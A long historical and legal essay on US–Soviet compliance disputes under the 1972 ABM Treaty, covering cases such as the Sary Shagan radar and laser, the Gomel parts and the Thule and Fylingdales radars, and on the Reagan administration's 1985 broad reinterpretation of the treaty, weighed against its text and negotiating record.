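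Of the eight cases, Graybeal ranked the Soviet use of an air-defence radar during ABM tests as the most important to American security. American intelligence noticed the radar operating during tests at the Sary Shagan range in Kazakhstan in 1973 and 1974. It belonged to the SA-5, the missile of the Tallinn system that had worried American analysts in the 1960s. If the radar was tracking warheads, the Soviet Union might be learning how to turn a large network of anti-aircraft missiles into a missile defence. But it might have been watching for stray aircraft or taking measurements for the test engineers.

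Whether this broke the treaty depended on the phrase "in an ABM mode", which the treaty did not define. A unilateral American statement of 1972 applied it to radars that took measurements during an ABM interceptor test at the same range, but exempted radars used for range safety or instrumentation. The United States therefore could not be sure of a violation even under its own definition.

The Soviet Union stopped the activity soon after the Americans raised it. The two commissioners then worked out a definition, which they initialled on 1 November 1978. Reagan's instructions for the 1988 treaty review, in Foreign Relations of the United States, quote parts of it. An interceptor counted as tested in an ABM mode if it had tried to intercept a strategic missile, or part of one, in flight, whether or not it succeeded. A practice target also counted if its flight path had the characteristics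 of a strategic missile's. A radar counted in either of two situations:

- it tracked and guided an ABM interceptor, or
- it tracked a strategic missile while working with an ABM radar that was guiding an interceptor.

A radar that only tracked a warhead was therefore not being tested in an ABM mode. The negotiators needed this limit because both countries had many radars that routinely tracked missiles. *Statement by Commissioner Buchheim* (1978) listed them, including early-warning, space-tracking and instrumentation radars. It added that a missile merely passing through some other radar's field of view did not count as tracking. It also limited where phased-array radars used as test instruments could be located. Those with a potential above three million, the threshold in Agreed Statement F, were allowed only at ABM test ranges. Smaller ones that measured strategic missiles were also allowed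 where test missiles were aimed, and the rest could go anywhere. *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov*, a matching declaration by the Soviet commissioner (not the defence minister of the same name), used the same words about fields of view and about taking future doubts to the commission. The definition therefore bound both governments, unlike the American statement of 1972.

The 1978 agreement also barred both sides from testing air-defence and ABM components at the same range at the same time. Soviet air-defence radars kept operating at Sary Shagan in somewhat different ways, and the United States complained again. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985) set a simpler rule that neither side would launch an ABM interceptor at a test range, or send a strategic missile towards it, while air-defence components were operating there. If a hostile or unidentified aircraft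 appeared during a launch, the range could use its air defences, but the government had to explain the event to the other side within 30 days.

This 1985 rule was easier to check than the 1978 definition. An analyst only had to know whether the air defences were operating during a launch, instead of determining what a radar was tracking and which other equipment it was working with.

The 1985 rule did not cover everything the Americans had complained about. Soviet crews sometimes ran ABM radars during launches of air-defence missiles, and sometimes ran both ABM and air-defence radars with no missile in the air. In 1988 the United States was still asking them to stop, and by early 1990 the Soviet Union had said it was willing to take steps to do so. The military danger had been small throughout. In 1978 the US government judged that the SA-5 would need much more testing, of a significantly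 different kind, and visible changes to other parts of the system before it could stop strategic missiles.

Graybeal saw a risk that governments would design tests to fall just outside precise definitions. The United States later defended one of its own experiments as falling outside such a definition. In Delta 180, part of the SDI programme, it deliberately made two orbiting vehicles collide, partly to test how to guide a weapon that destroys its target by hitting it. In his 1988 instructions, Reagan said this was not a test in an ABM mode because both vehicles were in orbit, neither followed the path of a ballistic missile, and they met too slowly to simulate a real interception. This defence was reasonable under the 1978 wording, but the experiment still gave American engineers practice in part of what a space-based interceptor would have to do.

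### A moved radar, false silos and a missed deadline

In 1975 the Soviet Union took apart an ABM radar, known in the West as Flat Twin, at Sary Shagan and set it up on the Kamchatka peninsula. The treaty allowed such radars only in permitted ABM areas and at test ranges, and the United States had not known of a range on Kamchatka. Soviet officials answered that the site was a test range, although they had never identified it as one. The two sides settled the matter by agreeing on how to designate test ranges in future.

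The move had taken months, whereas most earlier ABM radars had taken years to build. Article V banned mobile components, so this raised the question of whether Flat Twin was "mobile". During the negotiations, American delegates had told Soviet delegates that the word meant systems "designed to be moved frequently during their service life" and did not necessarily cover equipment shipped once from a factory to a site. Flat Twin was legal by that standard, and the US government concluded in 1978 that the new system was "clearly not mobile". A single site would have taken about half a year to build, and a nationwide system would have taken years.

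The United States had not raised the point in the commission by the 1979 hearing. Howard Stoertz, a senior intelligence officer, told the senators that the Soviet Union probably wanted equipment it could deploy quickly if either side abandoned the treaty. Preparing for breakout in this way was a real concern but did not violate the treaty. The Reagan administration nevertheless later called the radars a "potential violation".

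Another case came under the Interim Agreement, which barred new silos for intercontinental missiles. American intelligence found what looked like new silos under construction, but the Soviet commissioner said they were underground command centres. To prove it, the Soviet Union eventually had pieces of the structures laid out in the open for American satellites to photograph. The United States got its answer without sending an inspector to a secret Soviet site.

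The clearest Soviet breach of that period was a missed deadline. When a new missile submarine left for sea trials, the Soviet Union had four months to dismantle the older land-based launchers that the submarine's missiles replaced. In early 1976 it was late in dismantling about 41 launchers. The Soviet side admitted the delay before the United States could raise it, and gave a date for catching up. It also agreed to start no more sea trials of replacement submarines until it had caught up, which it eventually did. Graybeal knew of no other case in which the Soviet Union had broken the commission's procedures.

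The United States had less success in a dispute over the SS-19 missile. In 1972 the Soviet delegation had refused to define a "heavy" missile by its volume, so the United States had issued its own definition. The SS-19, which the Soviet Union began testing in April 1973, was bigger than that definition allowed. The United States complained in the commission in 1975, but the Soviet Union had never accepted the American limit. The two governments moved the question to the talks on the next offensive weapons treaty, SALT II, where the United States accepted the size of the SS-19 as the dividing line. The American definition of "ABM mode" had also been unilateral, but the Soviet Union could satisfy the United States on that issue by changing how it ran a test range, while on the SS-19 it would have had to give up a major new missile.

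The Soviet Union also raised complaints. It asked whether the United States had followed the agreed procedures when dismantling its unfinished ABM radar in Montana, and dropped the matter after receiving an explanation. In 1975 it suggested that Cobra Dane, a large American radar on Shemya Island in Alaska, was an illegal ABM radar, partly because it used many electronic parts made for an ABM radar. The United States answered that the radar was for observing Soviet missile tests, which made it a legal means of verification, and the Soviet Union did not pursue the question for several years.

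Soviet officials also asked about 177 old launchers for Atlas and Titan missiles. The United States had sold some of them, and Senator Frank Church mentioned one in his home state of Idaho that held pesticides. Graybeal thought the Soviet side raised the launchers partly to keep the number of complaints even between the two sides.

### Radar parts at Gomel

In early 1987 the Soviet Union dismantled Flat Twin radars at Sary Shagan and a smaller type, Pawn Shop, which fitted into a van-sized container. Later that year American intelligence spotted parts of one Flat Twin and an empty Pawn Shop container beside an electronics plant in Gomel, in Soviet Belarus. Another container had gone to Vnukovo, near Moscow. Soviet officials said the parts were for civilian use.

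The treaty banned deploying ABM radars at such places, but it did not define "deployment". The Soviet Union offered an inspection, which the treaty did not require. The United States accepted, then publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation before the inspectors had left. The inspectors visited both sites in December 1987 and reportedly found the radars in pieces, as the Soviet side had described them.

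The United States maintained its charge. Its legal argument in Reagan's 1988 instructions rested mainly on the base that Soviet workers had built at Gomel for the Flat Twin's pedestal. The United States regarded building the base as the start of deployment. It also cited the 1978 agreement, under which radars of a type tested in an ABM mode could not be deployed for any function outside ABM areas and test ranges. It demanded that the Soviet Union cut up or crush every part, including the base.

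The pedestal base gave the charge some substance, because a dismantled radar can be stored without one. Even so, the American compliance reports conceded that a missile defence at Gomel was unlikely. Graybeal, by then out of government, compared the case to taking an American radar from a test range back to its manufacturer, Raytheon, and leaving it there in pieces. He said neither would be a violation.

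The United States did not soften its public language after the August 1988 review. It described the radars as "illegally deployed" and reserved the right to respond. In October the Soviet Union offered to destroy the parts but still denied a violation. The two sides agreed on procedures in December, Soviet workers destroyed the parts that winter, and a second American inspection confirmed the destruction.

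Rules for dismantling radars at test ranges might have prevented the dispute. The Soviet Union proposed negotiating such rules, but the United States told its delegation to say it would respond only after the Soviets had resolved the Krasnoyarsk and Gomel issues.

### Thule and Fylingdales

The United States faced a stronger charge over two of its early-warning radars. When it signed the treaty, its warning stations at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in northern England, used a mixture of fixed antennas and rotating dishes. In July 1983 the US Air Force ordered a large phased-array radar for Thule. It had two faces, covered 240 degrees and began operating in 1987. In 1989 work started at Fylingdales on another, which would have three faces and cover the full circle, in a new building near the old radars.

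The Soviet Union based its objection on the same rules that the United States was using against Krasnoyarsk. Article VI required any new American warning radars to be on the edge of the United States, and neither Greenland nor England was. The Soviets therefore argued that the phased arrays fitted none of the exceptions in Agreed Statement F. Soviet officials raised the matter privately soon after the Americans had asked about Krasnoyarsk, and went public in 1985, when they offered to trade one case for the other.

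This timing suggests that the Soviets wanted something to bargain with, although the Air Force contract was also only months old when they first complained. They made the same charge among themselves in *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, the confidential paper of November 1987, which described the new radars as similar to ABM radars and forbidden outside national territory.

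Reagan's 1988 instructions set out the American defence, which was that Article VI restricted only radars deployed "in the future", meaning after 1972, and both stations were older. The treaty did not forbid a country to modernise an existing warning radar. On this view, the treaty had accepted the two sites as places for early warning, whatever equipment stood there, so replacing the equipment was not a new deployment. The American side added that the negotiators had wanted to keep large radars that could help a missile defence out of each country's interior, while preserving the early warning that both countries needed.

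The strongest argument for the new radars rests on the negotiators' purpose, because radars as far away as Greenland and Yorkshire could do little to guide interceptors over the United States. The argument from the text is weaker, because Agreed Statement F singled out phased arrays for their value in missile defence, and replacing dishes with them moved both stations into a more tightly restricted class. In 1986 the Aspen Strategy Group, a panel of American security experts, concluded that the treaty gave no "strong legal base" for the new radars. Its co-chairman was Brent Scowcroft, later national security adviser to George H. W. Bush. The group compared the change to replacing a fixed ABM radar with a mobile one, which nobody would have accepted as modernisation.

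Former members of the American delegation that negotiated the treaty disagreed about the radars at Thule and Fylingdales. Delegation leader Gerard Smith, legal adviser John Rhinelander and executive secretary Raymond Garthoff all thought the radars were probable violations. Rhinelander rated Thule at about 60 and Fylingdales at about 70 on a scale where 100 was the clearest possible violation. Graybeal, another member, defended both. The Air Force had told Congress in April 1980 that it would not build phased arrays at the two sites, partly because of "potential ABM Treaty conflicts".

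Reagan's instructions also applied the word "deployment" much more broadly to Gomel than to Thule. A pedestal base and some radar parts counted as deployment at Gomel, but a new radar in full operation at Thule did not. American lawyers could reply that the treaty had accepted a warning radar at Thule in 1972 and had never allowed an ABM radar at Gomel. That difference is real, but it does not explain why "deployment" should mean different things at the two sites.

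The dispute faded without an agreement on the law. By early 1990 the Soviet foreign minister was asking only for inspections. That February the United States agreed to let Soviet experts visit both sites, but it kept the radars.

### The laser at Sary Shagan

American officials had long worried about a building at Sary Shagan that housed lasers. The Defense Department described its laser as "believed capable of an antisatellite mission", though the CIA reportedly had doubts. The concern may have grown because outside observers could tell that the building used about five megawatts of electricity and had a beam director, the device that aims a laser, 1.5 metres across.

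The dispute was about what the laser at Sary Shagan could do, not about the treaty's wording. The treaty allowed both sides to develop and test fixed, land-based ABM weapons at agreed ranges, and Sary Shagan was one of them. The United States was building a large laser at its White Sands range in New Mexico under the same rule. The suspected Soviet weapon mattered in the debate over SDI, because supporters of the program argued that the Soviet Union was ahead in such technology.

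In July 1989 the Soviet government let a group of Americans inspect the building. They found a 20-kilowatt carbon-dioxide laser and a system combining 19 ruby lasers of five watts each. The largest American weapon laser produced about two megawatts, a hundred times as much as the carbon-dioxide laser, and the Defense Department judged that even this laser had only a very limited ability to attack satellites. The mirrors at Sary Shagan had no cooling, so they could not have handled a powerful beam, and the site lacked the optics to correct for distortion in the air. Soviet scientists said they used the lasers to track aircraft and had tried to track satellites, so far without success.

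The electricity supply had been a poor guide to the strength of the beam. Twenty kilowatts is 0.4 per cent of five megawatts, and the rest could have gone to other uses, such as other equipment or heating. Power use limits what a steadily running laser can produce, but the actual output may be well below that limit. The analysts had nevertheless been right that the building was a major laser site.

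The visit did not settle what the Soviet laser programme as a whole could do. The Defense Department pointed out that the Soviet Union had stronger lasers, including others at Sary Shagan. In August 1989 members of Congress saw a one-megawatt laser at Troitsk, near Moscow, which was fifty times as powerful as the one shown at Sary Shagan but had no beam director. John Hammond, who had run SDI's work on beam weapons, said the United States had built similar lasers ten years earlier. Some supporters of SDI suspected that the Soviet hosts at Sary Shagan had shown the visitors a harmless substitute, but intelligence officials confirmed that this was the facility that had worried them most.

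### What public accusation changed

In 1985 Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's Secretary of Defense, said the commission had "failed to resolve any significant compliance issue" and called it an "Orwellian memory-hole". Six years earlier, Graybeal had told the senators that it was an effective forum for raising and resolving questions. He was defending an institution he had helped to run, but the record supports him on the main point. The commission had resolved the questions about the suspected silos, settled which sites were test ranges and produced a joint definition of "ABM mode", which the treaty lacked.

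Weinberger had better grounds for impatience. About twelve years passed between the first sighting of the SA-5 radar and the 1985 rule. In a written answer after the hearing, Buchheim said that in every case either the Soviet Union had stopped the activity or the United States had learned enough to end its concern. But a test programme that stopped because its engineers had the data they wanted would also fit that description. By the time Weinberger spoke, the Soviet Union had been giving the same explanation of Krasnoyarsk for nearly two years.

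Secrecy also did political harm. In the late 1970s Melvin Laird, Nixon's former Secretary of Defense, wrote in Reader's Digest that the Soviet Union was repeatedly and flagrantly violating its treaties. Graybeal thought Laird had "stretched the facts considerably", but he said so in a closed session, and ordinary readers had no way to check Laird's claims.

From 1984 the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of a "continuing pattern" of violations. Moscow answered with charges of its own, and in 1984 it revived the complaint about Cobra Dane that it had dropped in the 1970s. Podvig points out that relations were already so poor that little could have made them worse. Despite the publicity, the commission kept working and could still settle matters privately. In June 1985 it produced the rule on test ranges and a second understanding, on reducing the risk of nuclear war,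 according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*.

It made charges harder to withdraw. In February 1990 the Bush administration reported "no known violations" of the 1978 definition of "ABM mode". But the same report, relying on the unilateral American statement of 1972, repeated that Soviet radar operations had "probably" violated the ban. It also maintained that Gomel had been a violation, although the Soviet Union had destroyed the parts a year earlier.

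American officials also became less willing to discuss details. The treaty banned launchers that could reload rapidly, and Soviet crews had reloaded two types of ABM launcher, in about two hours according to some press reports. The obvious next step was to define "rapid", but in 1988 Reagan instructed the delegation not to respond to the Soviet definition or discuss an American one, and to avoid technical discussion generally. His administration also wanted to skip the commission's second session that year. The United States had seen no such reloading since 1983 and had largely dropped the complaint by 1990, but the two sides never agreed on a definition.

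Gomel is some evidence that public pressure could work, since the Soviet Union destroyed the parts after the Americans publicly condemned it. But it had offered the inspection before the public charge, and by then Gorbachev's government was opening secret sites that no treaty required it to show, such as the laser building. Soviet leaders also still saw a use for the commission. In their November 1987 paper, the six officials advised keeping the American charges about mobile radars and air defences out of the coming summit and discussing them in Geneva.

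## The 1985 reinterpretation, clause by clause

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, said on Meet the Press that the ABM Treaty "approved and authorized" the development and testing of missile defences based on "new physical concepts" and ruled out only their deployment. Two days earlier officials had met to discuss an analysis by Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, that reached the same conclusion. Sofaer had completed it in about two and a half weeks. He had consulted only one of the treaty's American negotiators, Paul Nitze, who by then advised Reagan and Shultz on arms control. McFarlane's announcement surprised Shultz.

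The next day, Nitze told McFarlane in a secret memorandum, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, how far McFarlane had departed from earlier policy. Until that broadcast, the government had told Congress and US allies that Article V's bans covered every ABM component, whatever its technology. Nitze thought the legal question was ambiguous but saw little reason to force a decision on it. The administration's planned five-year, $26 billion SDI programme fitted within the traditional reading, even if Congress funded it in full.

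Nitze also saw a risk that McFarlane's position would weaken the American case against the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Agreed Statement F allowed radars for tracking objects in space, without any qualification. To call the Krasnoyarsk radar a violation, the United States had to read that exception in light of the whole treaty. McFarlane's position instead relied on reading one agreed statement apart from the articles around it. If Washington adopted that method, Moscow could use it to defend the radar.

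A week later Shultz announced a compromise. He said the new reading was "fully justified" but the question was "moot" because SDI would keep to the old one.

### The three passages in dispute

Article II first states the function of an ABM system, "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements" in flight. The phrase "currently consisting of" follows after a comma and introduces three components: ABM interceptor missiles, ABM launchers and ABM radars.

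In Article V, each party promises "not to develop, test, or deploy ABM systems or components" that are based at sea, in the air or in space, or are mobile on land.

Agreed Statement D is one of the side documents that the two delegations settled along with the treaty. Its stated purpose is to "insure fulfillment of the obligation not to deploy" ABM systems except as Article III allows. If "ABM systems based on other physical principles" were "created in the future", with components "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars, the two sides would discuss specific limits in the Standing Consultative Commission and agree on them by amending the treaty. "Other physical principles" was the negotiators' phrase for lasers, particle beams and anything else that might replace a missile or a radar.

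### Sofaer's argument

Sofaer's argument, published in the Harvard Law Review in 1986, starts with Article II. *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Harbour, 1989) quotes his claim that an ABM system must perform the stated function and also consist "of the type of components that existed 'currently'". On this view, "currently" limits the definition to the types of components that existed in 1972, so a laser that destroyed missiles would perform the function of an ABM system but would not count as one under the treaty.

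If that is right, Article V has the same limit and bans an orbiting radar or interceptor missile but not an orbiting laser. Only Agreed Statement D covers the laser, and it restricts deployment without mentioning development or testing. It even refers to such systems being "created" in the future, and Nitze's memorandum noted that both governments agreed this word could include development and testing.

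Sofaer next argued that the traditional reading makes Agreed Statement D redundant. Article III bans all deployment of ABM systems except for missiles, launchers and radars at the permitted sites. If "ABM systems" already included lasers, Article III alone would ban their deployment. Holmes and Weinrod (1987), in *Weighing the Evidence*, a Heritage Foundation paper, emphasized this argument because lawyers generally presume that every provision in a treaty has some effect. They added that the drafters had written "develop" and "test" into Article V and could easily have done the same in Agreed Statement D.

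Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee found further support for the reinterpretation in Article V. Its second paragraph bans launchers that reload rapidly but has no rule for lasers, which might fire continuously. The staff considered this a strange omission if the drafters thought Article V covered lasers. Senator McConnell (1987) placed their findings in the Congressional Record in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*.

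The last part of Sofaer's argument concerned the negotiations. Nitze wrote in his memorandum that the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic weapons, and that the Soviet Union had resisted and only reluctantly accepted the limit on deployment in Agreed Statement D. He added that the Soviet Union did not regard itself as bound by anything beyond the articles and the understandings it had accepted in writing. This was probably the argument that mattered most to people who distrusted the Soviet government. They could ask why the United States should refrain from testing a laser in orbit if the Soviet Union had never promised to do the same.

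According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, in May 1987 Reagan sent Congress a longer study, some 300 pages, in which Sofaer called the treaty's text ambiguous and listed three plausible readings. These were the traditional reading, the broad reading, which Sofaer supported, and a third under which a party could even deploy systems based on other physical principles.

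### How lawyers are supposed to read a treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out an order of evidence for interpreting a treaty. Interpreters begin with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also consider what the parties later said and did, if it shows that they agreed on a meaning. Interpreters can use records of the negotiations as supplementary evidence, to confirm a meaning or to find one when the other evidence leaves it unclear.

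Later practice ranks above the negotiating record because what governments do and say openly over many years is easier for both sides to check, and each has the chance to object. The negotiating record consists of notes that each side keeps for itself, often in secret, and these include positions that one side or the other later gave up.

The Reagan administration did not follow this order. It announced the broad reading on the basis of the text and the negotiating record, nearly two years before Sofaer finished his study of later practice.

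Whether the Convention bound either country was a little complicated. Nitze pointed out in *Broad Interpretation*, a March 1987 memorandum to Shultz, that the United States had signed but never ratified it, and that the Soviet Union had joined only in April 1986. He repeated an old American argument that the United States should not be bound by an interpretation Moscow did not accept for itself. For this reason, he wrote, the State Department had insisted on calling the broad reading "fully justified", while the Pentagon preferred "the legally correct interpretation". The State Department's phrase meant only that the reading was defensible. By then, however, the Soviet government was arguing publicly that the traditional reading was the only legal one, so it could hardly have claimed a right to test lasers in orbit while denying the United States the same right.

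### What the words support

Harbour's first answer to Sofaer is that a comma separates the definition from "currently consisting of", so the list that follows describes the ABM systems of 1972 without limiting the term to them. She admits that this "may be a very fine point". John Rhinelander, the American delegation's legal adviser, argued more simply that the drafters would have had no reason to add "currently" to "consisting of" unless they expected ABM systems to consist of something else later.

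The wording of Agreed Statement D is harder for Sofaer to explain. It uses the terms "ABM systems" and "components" for devices based on new principles, which would make no sense if those terms covered only the hardware of 1972. The sentence that uses them begins with the existing duty not to deploy ABM systems outside Article III, and a new laser could threaten compliance with that duty only if the duty already applied to lasers. Sofaer came close to granting this in 1987, when he wrote that the parties believed Articles I, II and III together barred the deployment of such devices. A supporter of the broad reading therefore cannot easily argue that the phrase "based on other physical principles" stretches the term "ABM systems" for that one sentence only. Article V uses the same term, and nothing in the text suggests a narrower meaning there.

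The order of drafting partly answers the redundancy argument. The negotiators worked out Agreed Statement D in January and February 1972, but they settled the wording of Article III that banned all other deployment only in late April, so Agreed Statement D was not redundant when they wrote it. Unlike Article III, it also gave a rough test, in the phrase "capable of substituting for", for separating a new component, which the treaty limited, from an adjunct, which it did not. It also set out what the parties should do when a new technology arrived, which Article III did not.

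Some overlap remains. Raymond Garthoff, another of the American negotiators, replied that the treaty had other redundancies, that Sofaer's interpretation also had them, and that no rule forbade them. That is fair, because the principle that every provision has some effect is only a presumption, and diplomats who have struggled for months over a point often state it twice.

The broad reading excludes lasers from Article II to permit testing, but this also makes the ban on deploying them harder to defend. If no article covers lasers, only Agreed Statement D prevents their deployment, and its operative words provide for discussion and agreement on "specific limitations". The Republican staff found that Agreed Statement D could reasonably be read as barring deployment without an amendment, but also that Moscow might claim a right to deploy fixed lasers after discussion, without American consent.

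The word "created" does not help Sofaer much. Under the traditional reading, each side could develop and test fixed, land-based lasers at its agreed ranges, so a country could create a laser weapon without putting one on an aircraft or a satellite. The staff's point about rapid reloading is better, but the paragraph they relied on names ABM launchers specifically, and Harbour accepts that provisions of that kind refer to 1972 hardware. The preceding paragraph, which bans mobile systems, uses the general term. Neither side could deploy a laser without first amending the treaty, so the drafters could leave limits on its rate of fire to that amendment.

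The treaty's purpose also favours the traditional reading. The ban on mobile systems protected the years of warning on which the treaty relied. Under the broad reading, either country could have tested any number of lasers in orbit, and a large enough test programme would have been hard to tell from the start of a deployment. *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) concluded that the change would destroy the treaty rather than alter it. The Republican staff argued that an unclear limit on a country's right to defend itself should be read as leaving the country as much freedom as possible. That principle might decide between two equally good readings, but it is less persuasive for a treaty whose whole object was to restrict defences.

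The text therefore supports the traditional reading, but a reader has to read several provisions together to see this. Even Stephen Solarz, a Democratic congressman who favoured that reading, complained of "ambiguities" in Agreed Statement D that the drafters should never have allowed. Sofaer had found a real weakness in the drafting, but it did not justify his reinterpretation.

### What the two governments said from 1972 to 1985

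Neither country tested a space-based laser against missiles in those years, as would be expected under the traditional reading. But as Harbour concedes, neither had the technology to run such a test. Their official statements are therefore better evidence of how they interpreted the treaty than the absence of tests is.

The main American documents are the Arms Control Impact Statements, which the president sent to Congress each year after the agencies concerned had reviewed them. From fiscal year 1979 to fiscal year 1985 they followed the traditional reading. The 1984 edition applied the ban on space-based systems to "directed energy technology (or any other technology)". Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, pointed out that supporters of the broad reading had found no official American statement from before October 1985 that expressly endorsed it. Nitze himself had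 publicly defended the traditional reading as late as May 1985.

Holmes and Weinrod replied that American statements were inconsistent, because many of them mentioned only a ban on deployment. The same argument arose over what the Nixon administration had told the Senate in 1972. Such statements do not help either side, since both readings forbid deployment, and saying that nobody could deploy a laser does not settle whether anyone could test one in space. The Heritage Foundation had been more candid in an April 1985 paper, six months before McFarlane's broadcast, when it argued that the text was ambiguous about new technology but acknowledged that remarks by American officials supported the restrictive view.

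Soviet statements are fewer. Supporters of the broad reading cited Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, who said in 1972 that the treaty placed no limits on "research and experimental work" on missile defence. But his remark fits either reading, because he did not mention lasers or space, and the treaty did let both sides experiment with fixed systems on land.

A conversation during the SALT II talks in March 1976 is more useful. The American side suggested including the word "currently" in a provision on multiple-warhead missiles. Viktor Karpov, who had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty and later handled the Krasnoyarsk dispute, objected. He said the word had been right for the ABM Treaty because that treaty had no end date and the parties expected new kinds of systems to emerge, but SALT II did not need it because it would expire. He said this seven years before Reagan announced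 SDI, so he cannot have been trying to obstruct that programme.

Later Soviet statements were more explicit, though they came from officials who wanted to stop SDI. In April 1983, a month after Reagan's speech, General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet General Staff said in an interview that Article V banned both sides from developing defences based on lasers, microwaves and beam weapons. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, made the same argument in Pravda on 4 June 1985. Neither man was reacting to the broad reading, because McFarlane had not yet announced it. Sofaer nevertheless claimed that Moscow had begun to express the traditional view only after October 1985, and his study of later practice did not mention Akhromeyev's article.

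Under the ordinary rules, this should have settled the matter. The American statements were numerous and consistent. The Soviet statements were sparser but agreed with them, and nobody has produced an official statement by either government from those thirteen years that plainly supports the broad reading.

### What the negotiators agreed in 1971 and 1972

Sofaer and Nitze relied most heavily on the negotiating record, and Harbour agrees that it contains the best evidence for their view. The record consists mainly of American cables, instructions and notes of conversations.

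In the summer of 1971, officials in Washington disagreed over whether the treaty should cover all ABM systems or only those using missiles and radars, a question they called the "esoteric" problem. Smith (1971), who headed the American delegation, argued in *Backchannel Message*, a private appeal to Nixon, that limiting only existing hardware would be "just a temporary truce" until better weapons arrived. One proposal would have allowed lasers to replace radars but not missiles. Smith objected that the Soviet Union could then cover its territory with laser sensors while the United States insisted on tight limits for radars. Nothing in the message shows that Nixon read it, although remarks he made on 10 August suggest that he knew Smith's position.

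Two days after those remarks, Nixon instructed the delegation, through National Security Decision Memorandum 127, to seek a ban on developing, testing or deploying any mobile ABM system, whatever its technology. For fixed systems on land, the delegation was to leave both sides free to develop and test new technologies but not to deploy them. The United States wanted to protect its secret research on fixed lasers. Nixon also instructed the negotiators not to discuss which technologies they had in mind.

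This secrecy badly damaged the written record. Soviet negotiators reasonably asked how they could limit something that nobody would describe. Holmes and Weinrod, citing Sofaer, denied that the Americans had been secretive, because the record contains many American references to lasers. In a conversation with Rhinelander in early 1987, Nitze recalled that Garthoff was allowed to mention lasers only at a later stage, which would explain both the early silence and the later references. A memorandum of that conversation is printed in Foreign Relations of the United States.

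**The ban on mobile systems.** On 17 August 1971 the American delegation proposed two paragraphs. The first banned mobile interceptors, launchers and radars, along with "other devices" that performed the same functions. The second banned the deployment of such devices even at fixed sites. The recorded Soviet objections were to the second paragraph. This is unsurprising, because lasers were then enormous and a fixed laser seemed much closer to being built than one in orbit.

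A working group led by Sidney Graybeal and Karpov took up the first paragraph in September. Karpov offered a shorter text that replaced the American list with the general phrase "ABM systems or their components". On 15 September he told the Americans that this phrase made the words about other devices unnecessary. Graybeal asked whether the Soviet text covered "any type of present or future components", and Karpov agreed that it did. The Americans gave up their wording on that understanding.

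Nitze replied to Rhinelander in that 1987 conversation that by "future" components Karpov might have meant only improved versions of the old ones, such as faster missiles and stronger radars. The word alone could mean that, but Karpov was explaining why the Americans no longer needed a phrase about devices *other than* missiles, launchers and radars. If he meant only better missiles and radars, his explanation did not address their concern.

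Nitze's argument was stronger on what the Soviet Union had formally accepted. Karpov gave his assurance orally, and it survives in American notes. No sentence in the treaty says that Article V covers lasers, and the Republican staff pointed out that the Soviet delegation had repeatedly kept explicit limits on future systems out of the article. In his March 1987 memorandum, Nitze wrote that the United States had tried to close the gap by banning devices that could substitute for the listed components and that "in that, we failed". Agreed Statement D was the compromise. Nitze was right that the American delegation failed to get the words it wanted, but Karpov's assurance is still very strong oral evidence, because he was the senior Soviet negotiator on the subject and gave it at a formal meeting in return for a change in the text.

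**How "currently" entered Article II.** The Soviet draft defined an ABM system by listing the three known components, while the Americans wanted to define it by its function. On 20 December 1971 Garthoff offered a text that gave the function first and then the components. Oleg Grinevsky, for the Soviets, asked for a connecting phrase such as "namely" or "consisting of". Garthoff reminded him that both sides recognised there could be future systems, and suggested "currently consisting of". The next day Grinevsky said his delegation agreed. He and a colleague called this a significant concession that some Soviet delegates had strongly opposed, which suggests they thought the word had an effect.

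The Republican staff answered, accurately, that the Soviet delegation had accepted "currently" only because the Americans assured it that another part of the treaty would deal with limits on future systems. Garthoff had explained that Article II contained definitions and imposed no obligations. But the assurance does not narrow the definition, because it concerned only where the treaty would set out the obligations. By December the delegations had already drafted one of them, the ban on mobile systems that Karpov and Graybeal had discussed in September.

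Harbour suggests that the Soviets also resisted because they feared a purely functional definition would cover their surface-to-air missiles, which they were determined to keep out of the treaty. Listing the current components after the definition eased that fear.

**Where Agreed Statement D came from.** The delegations still disagreed about deploying new technologies at fixed sites. In December 1971 the Soviet delegate Aleksandr Shchukin asked why the treaty should forbid devices that might make the permitted defences more efficient. Nitze replied that a limit of 100 interceptors could become meaningless if something much more capable replaced them. Shchukin then suggested that neither side deploy such devices until both had agreed on specific limits, and this idea became Agreed Statement D.

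Several Soviet remarks during these talks fit the traditional reading. Vadim Chulitsky argued in December that a special ban on future systems was unnecessary because the ban on mobile systems was already "adequate to cover the problem". In January 1972 Nitze described the emerging agreement as resting on Articles I and III, and Shchukin added "and also in the light of Article II". Shchukin's addition makes sense only if he thought the definition in Article II covered future technologies.

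Rhinelander's final legal analysis for the delegation, dated 20 May 1972, stated that Article V banned any mobile device that could replace a missile, launcher or radar, and gave "an air-based 'killer' laser" as an example. The analysis is good evidence of what the American negotiators believed they had achieved, but it cannot prove what the Soviet negotiators believed. Nitze was almost the only American negotiator who later supported the reinterpretation.

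The record is less clear than defenders of the traditional reading sometimes suggested, because some of the most important evidence consists of remarks that only one side wrote down. But Sofaer's argument depends on treating the recorded Soviet resistance as resistance to a ban on lasers in space, when it mostly concerned fixed lasers and air defences.

### What each reading allowed

The two readings differed less in practice than the public argument suggested. Both left laboratory research unrestricted, and both prohibited deploying a laser defence without a further agreement. The table applies both readings to four devices.

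| Device | Traditional reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed laser on the ground, powerful enough to replace an interceptor | Develop and test at an agreed range; deploy only after amending the treaty | Develop and test anywhere; deploy only after amending the treaty |
| Laser of the same kind in space | Laboratory research only | Develop and test in space; deploy only after amending the treaty |
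| Rocket interceptor based in space | Laboratory research only | Laboratory research only, according to Nitze and most lawyers; the Pentagon disagreed |
| Infrared sensor on an aircraft that assists an ABM radar but cannot replace it | Develop, test and deploy | Develop, test and deploy |

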